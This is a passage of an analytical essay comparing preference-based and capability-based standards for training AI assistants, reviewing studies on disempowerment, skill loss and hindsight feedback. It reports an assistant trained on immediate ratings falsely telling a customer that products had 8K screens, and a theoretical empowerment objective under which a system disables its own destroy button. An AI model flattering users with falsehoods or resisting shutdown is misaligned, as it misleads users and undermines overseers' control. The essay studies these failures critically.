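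A capability theorist would ask whether Nina can still have a difficult conversation with her boyfriend in person. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) similarly proposes judging emotional support by how a user's coping, autonomy and social connections change over time. It treats reliance and autonomy as separate, since someone can use an assistant's suggestions constantly and still set her own goals and reject what she dislikes. This seems right, because if Nina had trouble finding words after a stroke, the messages might be what lets her keep the relationship going. The number of messages therefore does not show that she has lost anything.

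The two standards differ if Nina, after thinking it through fully, is happy for the assistant to do the talking permanently. On an idealized-preference view, no concern remains. A capability theorist would still want her to be able to take over again, and might have the assistant occasionally suggest that she write the first draft.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, during one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and left about 110,000. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk:

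- *Reality distortion:* the assistant may lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that her neighbour is spying on her.
- *Value judgement distortion:* the user lets the assistant decide what is right, or who is a good person.
- *Action distortion:* the user hands over decisions and actions that involve her values, such as what to say to a partner.

These ratings measure only the *potential* for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she did next. The researchers also looked for *actualized* distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against her own values.

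| | Severe potential | Actualized, share of all conversations | Did these users show regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048 per cent | Mostly not; they went on believing |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found | No cases to judge by |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018 per cent | Yes, but the definition requires it |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. In a check of 50 conversations, Opus's ratings matched a person's 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. That agreement is good enough to compare topics, but a few mistakes could noticeably change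 a rate as low as 1 in 6,000.

The researchers also examined about 564,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8 per cent of them, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose over the period, though the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

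The pattern changes where users seem to have acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with actualized action distortion well below the baseline. But Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably.

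The study cannot show that people generally come to regret sending messages that an assistant wrote. The researchers counted an action as distorted only if the user regretted it, resented it or recognised that it did not reflect her own judgement. This excludes users who sent Claude's message and were delighted with the result, so the low ratings in this group are unsurprising. The paper also reports low ratings for actualized value judgement distortion, which again requires regret or discomfort. That result deserves little weight because the researchers found no case of it in the main sample and had no example to check their classifier against.

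High ratings from misled users are more informative. A developer might try to get closer to informed preferences by asking users to rate a reply a week later. That might help with Nina's messages, since by then she would know how her boyfriend took them. It would not help if the assistant had persuaded a user that her neighbour was spying on her, because her later rating would rest on the same false belief.

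### What the scoring model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, the kind of scoring model that preference learning produces. Its developers meant it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers used Claude to invent 360 conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. The share of distorting replies hardly changed as the batches grew, though it would have fallen if the model discouraged distortion. So the model did not favour distortion as clearly as users' own ratings seem to, but it did little to prevent it.

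In one of these conversations, it is one o'clock and a user with a report due at five has not eaten, can't think straight and asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply orders the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The other recommends nearly the same thing, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores work as in the common version of preference learning, the model predicts that about 73 per cent of people would pick the first reply.

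Sharma and colleagues class the orders as disempowering, which seems doubtful. Someone too hungry to think might well be glad, after eating, that the assistant had told them what to do. They also acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", so the test may partly measure how politely a reply treats the user's autonomy.

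### Outcomes and capacities

The study's definition of disempowerment is close to an idealized-preference standard. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Someone who is not disempowered in any of these ways has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values, which is much of what Harsanyi asks of "true" preferences. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing wants. They do not require complete information or faultless reasoning, so their standard is nearer to informed preferences than to fully idealized ones.

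They also state that their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". Losing a skill makes a person less empowered only if she needs it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. For example, they do not consider someone less empowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS.

A capability theorist could agree about the stars, since a device can give a traveller a real opportunity to reach her destination. But even though she arrived today, the theorist would still want to know whether she can afford the device, who can switch it off and what she would do if it failed.

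The two standards differ more over a person's circumstances. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. The same goes for someone who values close friendships but lives too far from other people to keep them. Nussbaum would say that both lack central capabilities. The researchers chose a narrow definition partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They suggest that later work examine how AI might reduce the range of actions open to people.

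A capability standard would have measured whether users could deal with the next quarrel, assignment or job application, and whether they had more options than before. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes one such measure. It bases a person's power on her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and would register gains as well as losses. If Claude told a woman about free training for electricians near her home, she would gain an opportunity, but the conversation would score "none" on the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, as would a conversation that taught her nothing.

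A capability standard would also have directed attention to different conversations. Education and career came up in about 38 per cent of the sample, and fewer than 1 per cent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion. If assistants are causing people to lose skills, many of the losses probably occur in these conversations.

### Finished code for a learner

The study's instructions for rating conversations cover a case much like Tomas's. If a student hands in a science paper that an AI system wrote, the classifier should record no action distortion, even though the student may have learned less. If the paper is for an ethics class, the classifier should record mild distortion, because the topic involves the student's values. The instructions also tell it not to consider whether users should be developing their own skills. A capability theorist would see less difference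 between the two students, since each has missed a chance to learn.

Recent experiments suggest that the loss can be substantial. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 participants who had AI help with 26 who did not. Those with help averaged 89 per cent on a coding assessment, against 69 per cent for the others, but did worse on retention quizzes. At the later quiz, 41 per cent of them could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Forgetting the code does not necessarily mean they were unable to program, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a broader effect in randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their performance on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more readily.

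The effect seems to depend on how people use the help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, notes that the harm in those trials fell mainly on participants who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz and saved no significant amount of time. By contrast, in a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the benefit went to participants who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

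Tomas may know none of this, so an idealized-preference view cannot rely only on what he says he wants. If he hopes to become a data analyst, he would presumably care about learning once he understood what he was giving up. If he is a poet who has to pass one technical course, he might still ask for the code even then. He might also wish he were the sort of person who cared, in which case his meta-preference is for a lesson. Whether he is cheating is a separate question about what he owes his teachers, not about what is good for him.

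On the capability approach, an assistant has a reason to offer a user who asks for code an explanation along with it, because not learning to program now may close off jobs for him later. Nussbaum's list includes an adequate education, though not programming, and the approach doesn't require the assistant to force a lesson on him. The assistant could also encourage him to notice how he is using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking when an assistant gives them this kind of metacognitive feedback.

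*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours, including whether they encourage learning and whether they leave important decisions to the user, and finds low-to-moderate support overall. A developer should be careful about maximising such a score, because encouraging Tomas to learn helps if he wants to be an analyst but is a small nuisance if he is the poet and knows what he is giving up. In the poet's case, an assistant following an idealized-preference view would leave out the offer to teach him, while a capability theorist could include it once, so the responses would differ by a sentence or two.

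### Making peace with a badly paid job

Rosa's request is a meta-preference, because she wants to stop wanting better pay. Her actual preferences and her meta-preferences therefore both favour what Baber calls life-adjustment, such as help with feeling less bitter. An assistant guided by her idealized preferences would first find out what she knows. She may not know that another hotel pays more, or that her employer is breaking the law. If she has looked into this and found nothing better, she would probably still want some peace of mind. A capability theorist would also start by finding out what she knows.

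Listing her options is not enough, since some may be useless to her. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) use Sen's distinction between formal rights and real opportunities to test AI models' advice. They wrote 400 requests for help from fictional people in over 80 regions, based them on human rights reports, and left the obstacles unstated, as people usually do. An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving advice the person could follow, by 24 per cent on average. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. No model averaged above 3.1 for safety.

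If Rosa's visa depends on her employer, she could lose both her job and her right to stay if she follows advice to report the hotel. An assistant that tries to expand her opportunities could then do her more harm than one that just helps her relax. Still, usable advice meets only part of a capability standard. Rosa can easily do a breathing exercise before her shift, but it won't change her opportunities.

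By Sharma and colleagues' definition, an assistant that helps Rosa accept her job does nothing wrong, as long as her beliefs are accurate and her values are her own. In an example from Anthropic's summary, someone is deciding whether to quit her job, and Claude would disempower her by giving her false ideas about her suitability for other roles. An assistant that told Rosa she could never do better would therefore fail the standard, but one that calmed her down and left her underpaid would not.

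Suppose Rosa knows everything relevant, values calm more than money and would still keep the job. Both standards allow the assistant to help her feel less resentful, since spending the night resenting her pay will not raise it. But a capability theorist would not let the assistant tell her that the pay is fair, or let its developer count the conversation as a complete success. If thousands of cleaners got the same help, hotels might get fewer complaints from them, and the low pay could last longer. A standard based on Rosa's informed preferences about her own life would not take that effect into account.

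### One recommendation or a range

If Joe asks which laptop to buy, the assistant should probably recommend a single laptop under any of the four standards. Joe takes whichever dessert comes first, so given a list of five laptops, he might just buy the first. A recommendation leaves the other laptops on the market, but if Joe learns about products only through the assistant, an option it never mentions is hardly open to him.

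Suppose he has to choose between two medical treatments, one more likely to cure him and the other with milder side effects. If he has no settled view of how to weigh these, an assistant that picks one treatment is deciding for him how much each consideration matters. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their rating instructions. An assistant that recommends a job because the user has said he values stability is applying the user's values. If it recommends the job because it pays more, it is adding a value of its own, unless the user has said that pay comes first.

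The idealized-preference and capability standards therefore both favour asking Joe what matters to him, or explaining both treatments. A capability theorist would add that practical reason is a central capability, and that choosing a treatment is an important use of it. But Joe doesn't have to decide without help. He could hear both options and then ask for a recommendation.

He might also decide, with full information, to let the assistant make all his major decisions from now on. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a problem in itself, and an idealized-preference view could accept the arrangement if Joe would never regret it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated objective while gradually reducing the person's capacity to revise it. A capability theorist would count that as a loss even if Joe never wanted to revise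 his objective, and as a reason for the assistant to keep showing him alternatives.

### An ascetic life

Anton has spent two years living with hermits, has talked to a doctor about fasting and has no dependants. He asks for help giving away his savings and planning a life with little food or company. All four standards favour helping him. The capability approach does so because he could have eaten well and enjoyed company if he had wanted to.

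The standards differ if the plan cannot be undone. Anton may want no route back, because he thinks a vow he could easily break is worth less. His informed preferences then favour giving everything away. A capability theorist would be uneasy, since in ten years Anton might be ill, poor and unable to return. But the duty to guarantee him medical care and a minimum income falls mainly on his society, not on an assistant. If he lives somewhere with good public services, he can give everything away and still have much of what Nussbaum thinks he is owed. The assistant could reasonably point out which steps are irreversible and then help him.

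In practice, the harder problem is recognising a user like Anton. In their study's rating instructions, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a severely vulnerable user who eats dangerously little, feels in control for the first time and asks for meal plans to keep it up. Someone who fasts for religious reasons might describe the experience in similar words. On an idealized-preference view, the two differ because illness may be distorting what the first user wants, while on the capability view they differ because his health is failing and he may not really be able to stop. Before helping with the meal plan, an assistant that followed either view would need to ask about the user's health and whether he could start eating normally again.

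## Which standard can serve as a training target

An assistant will ask about a user's health before writing her a meal plan only if its training has rewarded questions like that. A developer who has picked one of the four standards still has to turn it into a score that a computer can calculate from data people can supply. An assistant that gets very good at earning that score also tends to find ways of earning it that nobody intended.

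| Standard | Data it needs | How to score an answer | What can go wrong under heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | People's picks between answers | Predict which answer they would pick | Flattery and false good news |
| Idealized preferences | Picks by people who know more or have thought longer | Predict what they would pick then | The assistant exploits whatever they still don't know |
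| Meta-preferences | What people say about their own wants | Check whether they endorse how they have changed | The assistant changes people until they endorse it |
| Capabilities | What people could do, with and without help | Measure the goals within their reach | Trivial options pile up, or people can do things only with the assistant |

In 2020, Gabriel distinguished six things a developer might align an AI system with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, or interests, or moral values. Gabriel found problems with each and looked for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Developers have since relied heavily on choices between answers, which are closest to revealed preferences.

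### Inferring wants from choices

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It uses Baber's word "preferentist" for a cluster of assumptions behind most alignment research. Two of these are that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and that aligning a system with someone means satisfying her preferences as far as possible.

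Researchers often make the first assumption precise by supposing that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(*β* × expected utility), where *β* measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. With two options, this becomes the formula used in preference learning, except that the difference in expected utility is multiplied by *β*.

Suppose someone picks the first option 73 per cent of the time. Her choices fit a preference for it of strength 1 with a *β* of 1, and they fit a strength of 2 with a *β* of 0.5 equally well. They even fit a preference of strength 1 for the *other* option with a *β* of −1, meaning she tends to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who show that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones like this. To infer people's preferences from their choices, a developer has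 to assume something about how people choose wrongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a preference ranking does not record. They propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

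This better explains what raters do. Raters who follow instructions about honesty are judging whether an answer meets a norm, and their choices need not express what they want overall. But people still have to decide whether a good assistant would mention the moulding jobs to someone who asked only about her neck.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has not yet used what she bought. She has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant has influenced her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for raising people's hopes. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

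1. The assistant advises a simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A second model simulates how the purchase turns out, without seeing what the assistant said.
4. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, learns the outcome and then picks the better of two such interactions.
5. The developers train the assistant on these picks in the usual way.

In the simulated shop, the assistant can see each product's features but the customer cannot. A purchase that fails to meet her requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a $500 purchase scores 0.8 if the cheapest suitable product was $400.

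During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. The version that Liang and colleagues trained with hindsight told her the truth.

They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
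|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The two assistants' results in the first row are almost the same, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one. These results are good evidence that informed preferences can improve training when people lack facts. But Liang and colleagues gave each participant a requirement to meet. Like Harsanyi's Ron, who wanted to recover but was wrong about the medicine, the participants had a fixed aim and could be mistaken only about how to achieve it.

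The study also had a gap, because participants who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, while buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirement. If an assistant had talked someone out of a good purchase, she would not have found out what she had missed. Jayamma is in much the same position, because she never finds out what moulding would have been like.

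Liang and colleagues also trained a version with fuller information about outcomes, and a developer could extend this to the options a person passed up. That is manageable when the choice is among three televisions, but a life has too many missed alternatives to show them all, so somebody has to choose which to include.

Because the simulator never sees the conversation, the assistant gains nothing by misleading it. But a consistent mistake in the simulator can affect training. If it wrongly predicted that women who asked for skilled work would lose their jobs, the assistant would learn not to suggest asking for such work.

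### Talking before rating

People can learn facts in hindsight without examining why they want what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks them why. In the paper's first study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character gather apples among its neighbours and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

The system first shows each person a varied set of scenes, and she says whether each one is respectful and explains why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. She can revise her answers if this changes her mind. Next, the system shows her the scene for which the model is least able to predict her verdict. If *p* is the predicted chance that she will call a scene respectful and *q* the chance that she will not, the uncertainty is 1 − |*p*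 − *q*|. A scene at 55 and 45 per cent scores 0.9, while one at 90 and 10 per cent scores 0.2. A language model then uses the whole conversation as context to judge new scenes on her behalf.

With the dialogue, the model matched people's later verdicts 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent without it, adjusted for uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the model matched their verdicts 65 per cent of the time with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it. Both studies used GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards, so newer models might do better.

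Blair and colleagues pooled everybody's verdicts about respect to train one small network. It did no better than chance, even though it had 21 times as much data as the networks they trained for each person. People meant different things by "respect". Pooling worked well on the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more. A scoring model that combines many raters' verdicts may therefore lose the differences that an idealized-preference view is supposed to preserve.

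Several participants revised their idea of respect during the dialogue, after the system suggested features they had not considered. They judged the test scenes after the dialogue, so part of the improvement may come from recording views that it had just changed.

That may be what reflection should do, but the system's suggestions then matter a great deal. Suppose Meera uses such a system to work out what she wants from an assistant. If it asks whether she has considered earning her own money, she may reach a different conclusion than if it asks about her parents' feelings. Nussbaum's question about which videos count as enlightening also applies to these prompts.

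### Endorsement from the final state

A person's preferences may also change over months of use. *Constructive Alignment* therefore proposes training an assistant on whole histories, in which a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences change together. The assistant tries to improve her estimated well-being within five limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the history when she judges it by her final preferences.

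This works well for someone who regrets an impulse, but someone whose preferences have adapted judges the past by those adapted preferences. Suppose the desire of Rosa, the hotel cleaner, for better pay is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and would stay there if she were left alone. An assistant that soothes her lowers it by half a point a week, so after ten weeks it is at 3, and she is glad of the change and not at all dissatisfied with the history.

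A second limit, on influence, might prevent this. It compares Rosa's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention, and adds up the differences over time. Here the total is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + ... + 5 = 27.5. If the developer allows a total of at most 10, the assistant is not allowed to do this.

But the same rule can keep people resigned to their situation. Suppose Jayamma would stay at 3 if left alone, and an assistant that told her about better jobs raised her by half a point a week. The total is again 27.5, so the rule forbids the assistant from telling her.

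The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where a person's preferences already reflect structural harm. It suggests that other baselines may suit other settings, such as, in education, what a human tutor would do. To choose a baseline for Jayamma, we would have to say how a woman's hopes ought to develop, which is the judgement that preference theorists wanted to avoid.

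The other limits help only some people. One prevents the assistant from making factual errors worse and may allow it to correct them, but it does not apply to moral beliefs such as Sarala's view that widows should eat little. Another requires that short-term wants and deeper values not conflict too much, but a thoroughly resigned person may have no such conflict. The last requires the assistant to keep people's options open when their preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable, and settled resignation is none of these. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on real users.

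### Counting the goals within reach

A capability theorist would rather not depend on anyone's final preferences. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes this approach to its limit, with a system that forms no beliefs about what people actually want. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the chance *C* that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced slightly if she would have to wait. Her power, in bits, is

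log₂ (sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

The paper's preferred setting squares each probability, so unreliable opportunities count for less. Ignoring delays, a woman who can only carry bricks has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she could also be certain of getting a moulding job, she would have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the owner says women may apply but hires only half of those who do, she has log₂ (1 + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits. The measure thus reflects Sen's distinction between formal permission and real opportunity.

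It also allows for human mistakes. Someone like Joe may choose badly from a long menu, so once the menu passes a certain length, each new option lowers his power. In a simple case the best number of options is about e^*β* − 1, or about six if his *β* is 2. The system would also tend to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, such as giving away Anton's savings, and would do it once he confirmed.

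When the system serves many people, it gives the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting, no gain to three others in the same position could make up for taking away a person's only alternative. Nussbaum similarly does not let wealth make up for a missing capability.

Ignoring actual goals, however, makes everything depend on which goals count as possible. If carrying bricks on a blue cloth and carrying them on a red cloth are two goals, being able to choose the cloth is worth a full bit. Counting options has long had this problem. The paper suggests drawing the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. That might leave out the cloths, but it still would not show that skilled work matters more than a second flavour of jelly.

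A developer could weight the goals by how likely the person is to have them, which the paper mentions as a middle way. If carrying and moulding each get a weight of 0.5, adding the moulding job still gives her one bit. But suppose the system watches Jayamma for a year and gives carrying 0.99 and moulding 0.01. Adding the job then gives her only log₂ (1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. Learning what she wants has made the system useful to her in other ways, but her resignation has reduced the measured value of the opportunity to almost zero.

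Two other failures matter for assistants. If Nina's assistant is always available, she can reach just as many goals with it as if she could write her own messages, so the measure does not reflect her dependence. The paper proposes making the system assume that it might fail or turn against her. The second failure is more serious. In one of the paper's simple models, the system usually lets people pause it, but it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. Few developers would want to train a powerful system on an objective with that consequence. The paper is purely theoretical and calls for independent attempts to find further faults.

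### Stopping at a decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a working assistant on a related idea. They reason that when a programmer writes something predictable, she has little influence over what happens next, so an assistant should write those parts and stop where she has a real choice to make.

The method needs no ratings. A language model reads a finished program and estimates the chance of each successive piece of text. Suppose the next four pieces have chances of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three have a combined chance of about 0.81, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 0.32. So the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

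In a study of 18 people, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one, whose suggestions were nearly twice as long. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of this assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the ordinary one's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from this assistant. In simulations where another model took the place of the programmer, this assistant also led to many more correct programs.

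An assistant that stops at the right moment is less annoying, but the study didn't measure whether it leaves people more capable. It measured enjoyment and accepted text, so its results show mainly that the method satisfies preferences. The predictable lines may be the ones a beginner like Tomas needs to practise.

Predictability is also a doubtful guide outside programming. If nearly every woman at a kiln applies to carry bricks, an assistant that fills in the predictable parts of an application will fill in "carrier". Custom would then determine which job she applied for, and the assistant would not recognise that she had a choice. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems and left other uses to later work.

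### A minimum and a plan

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use both standards. In their account, the lives open to a person depend on her resources, her own characteristics and the society around her. An AI system may not act in a way that leaves her without any life that meets a minimum level of each central capability. Beyond that, what helps her depends on her well-informed and considered plan of life, which London and Heidari distinguish from her everyday preferences.

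The model allows a person to prefer a life below the minimum, as Anton does. He may fast, provided he could live otherwise. But if an assistant transfers his savings and this leaves no adequate life open to him, the assistant has broken the rule, no matter how carefully he thought about the transfer.

The rule is much weaker for people who are already deprived. If no life open to Jayamma meets the minimum, London and Heidari say that the least we owe her is not to make things worse. Advice about posture passes that test. They expect real assistance to do more and help people pursue projects that matter to them, but then her considered plan matters again.

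London and Heidari do not intend anyone to automate their criteria. To apply them, an assistant would need to know about a user's money, health and society, and few people provide all of that when they ask about something like neck pain. Their model is more useful to designers deciding what a system should never do.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third option, which is to record people's values and the reasons behind them in a structured form instead of correcting their preferences. Like Nussbaum, Edelman and colleagues think that such corrections rely on standards from outside the preferences themselves.

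In one example, a language model interviews people about how an assistant should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether an answer was compassionate, rather than collecting slogans for or against abortion. One value can then improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it.

An interview like this would probably reveal more about Jayamma's values than asking her to choose between answers, however many times. She might say that she pays attention to whether her children eat, and to whether a job would tie her to people she regards as enemies. But Meera could describe her devotion to the household in the same form. Edelman and colleagues deliberately leave the content of people's values open, so their method is better at excluding slogans and passing urges than at finding values that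 hardship or upbringing has narrowed. They also admit that the work is still mostly theoretical.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI write down

Developers often state their standards in ordinary prose. In Constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to judge and revise answers, and the results become training data. Such principles could express any of the four standards.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude takes a position on reliance that is closest to an idealized-preference view. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, for example when someone wants code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing and to respect their right to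 make decisions about their own lives.

So Claude should treat Tomas much as an idealized-preference view would. A capability theorist could appeal to the document's mention of his interest, but the document does not list opportunities that would determine what that interest is.

OpenAI starts closer to actual preferences. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for mistakes. Because human agency is a separate value, an assistant might have a reason to protect Nina's ability to speak for herself while it writes the message she asked for. But if that reason conflicts with a clear and considered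 instruction, faithfulness seems likely to take priority.

Edelman and colleagues criticise both Constitutional AI and the Model Spec for relying on unstructured text. They imagine a student who asks for answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told only to be helpful might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, and the instruction doesn't specify which. OpenAI, by contrast, has retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

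Capable models interpret prose well, and both documents give much more detail than "be helpful". But a phrase like "endorse on reflection" requires the assistant to guess what the user would endorse after reflecting, and it will base that guess on what its training has taught it about people like the user.

### Which differences current methods could detect

Developers can already detect many differences between what people want now and what they would want with better information. They can collect ratings before and after people learn the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did. The information has to come from a source other than the user's own report, because users in Sharma and colleagues' study who seemed to act on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

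Meta-preferences are harder to determine, but developers can at least ask about them. They could run a reflective dialogue with Nina several times, raising different considerations each time. If she always rejects her reliance on the assistant, that is a good reason to train it to write less for her. If she approves when they mention convenience and disapproves when they mention honesty, she may have no settled view to train on, much as Joe has none about dessert.

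A developer could extend the randomized trials on skill loss to find people for whom idealized preferences and capabilities conflict. Participants would use an assistant for some weeks and then work without it. The researchers would show them how much skill they had lost, explain what it might have been good for, and ask whether they would use the assistant in the same way again. The two standards conflict for participants who lost an ability and would gladly lose it again. Such trials would be slow and expensive, but they need no new technology.

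An easier test could show whether other people's low expectations have affected an assistant's answers. The developer sends the same question about neck pain twice, once as a male brick carrier and once as a female one, and checks whether the assistant mentions brick moulding only to the man. That difference would be hard to defend as respect for the woman's preferences, since she asked the same question, though it would not prove which answer was better.

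None of these methods would identify Sarala as deprived. She knows the facts, has thought about them and is content, so she would give a favorable answer in a rating after the outcome, in a reflective dialogue and when looking back from her final preferences. An evaluator would have to decide beforehand that eating enough matters, whatever she says about it, and then find out how much she eats.
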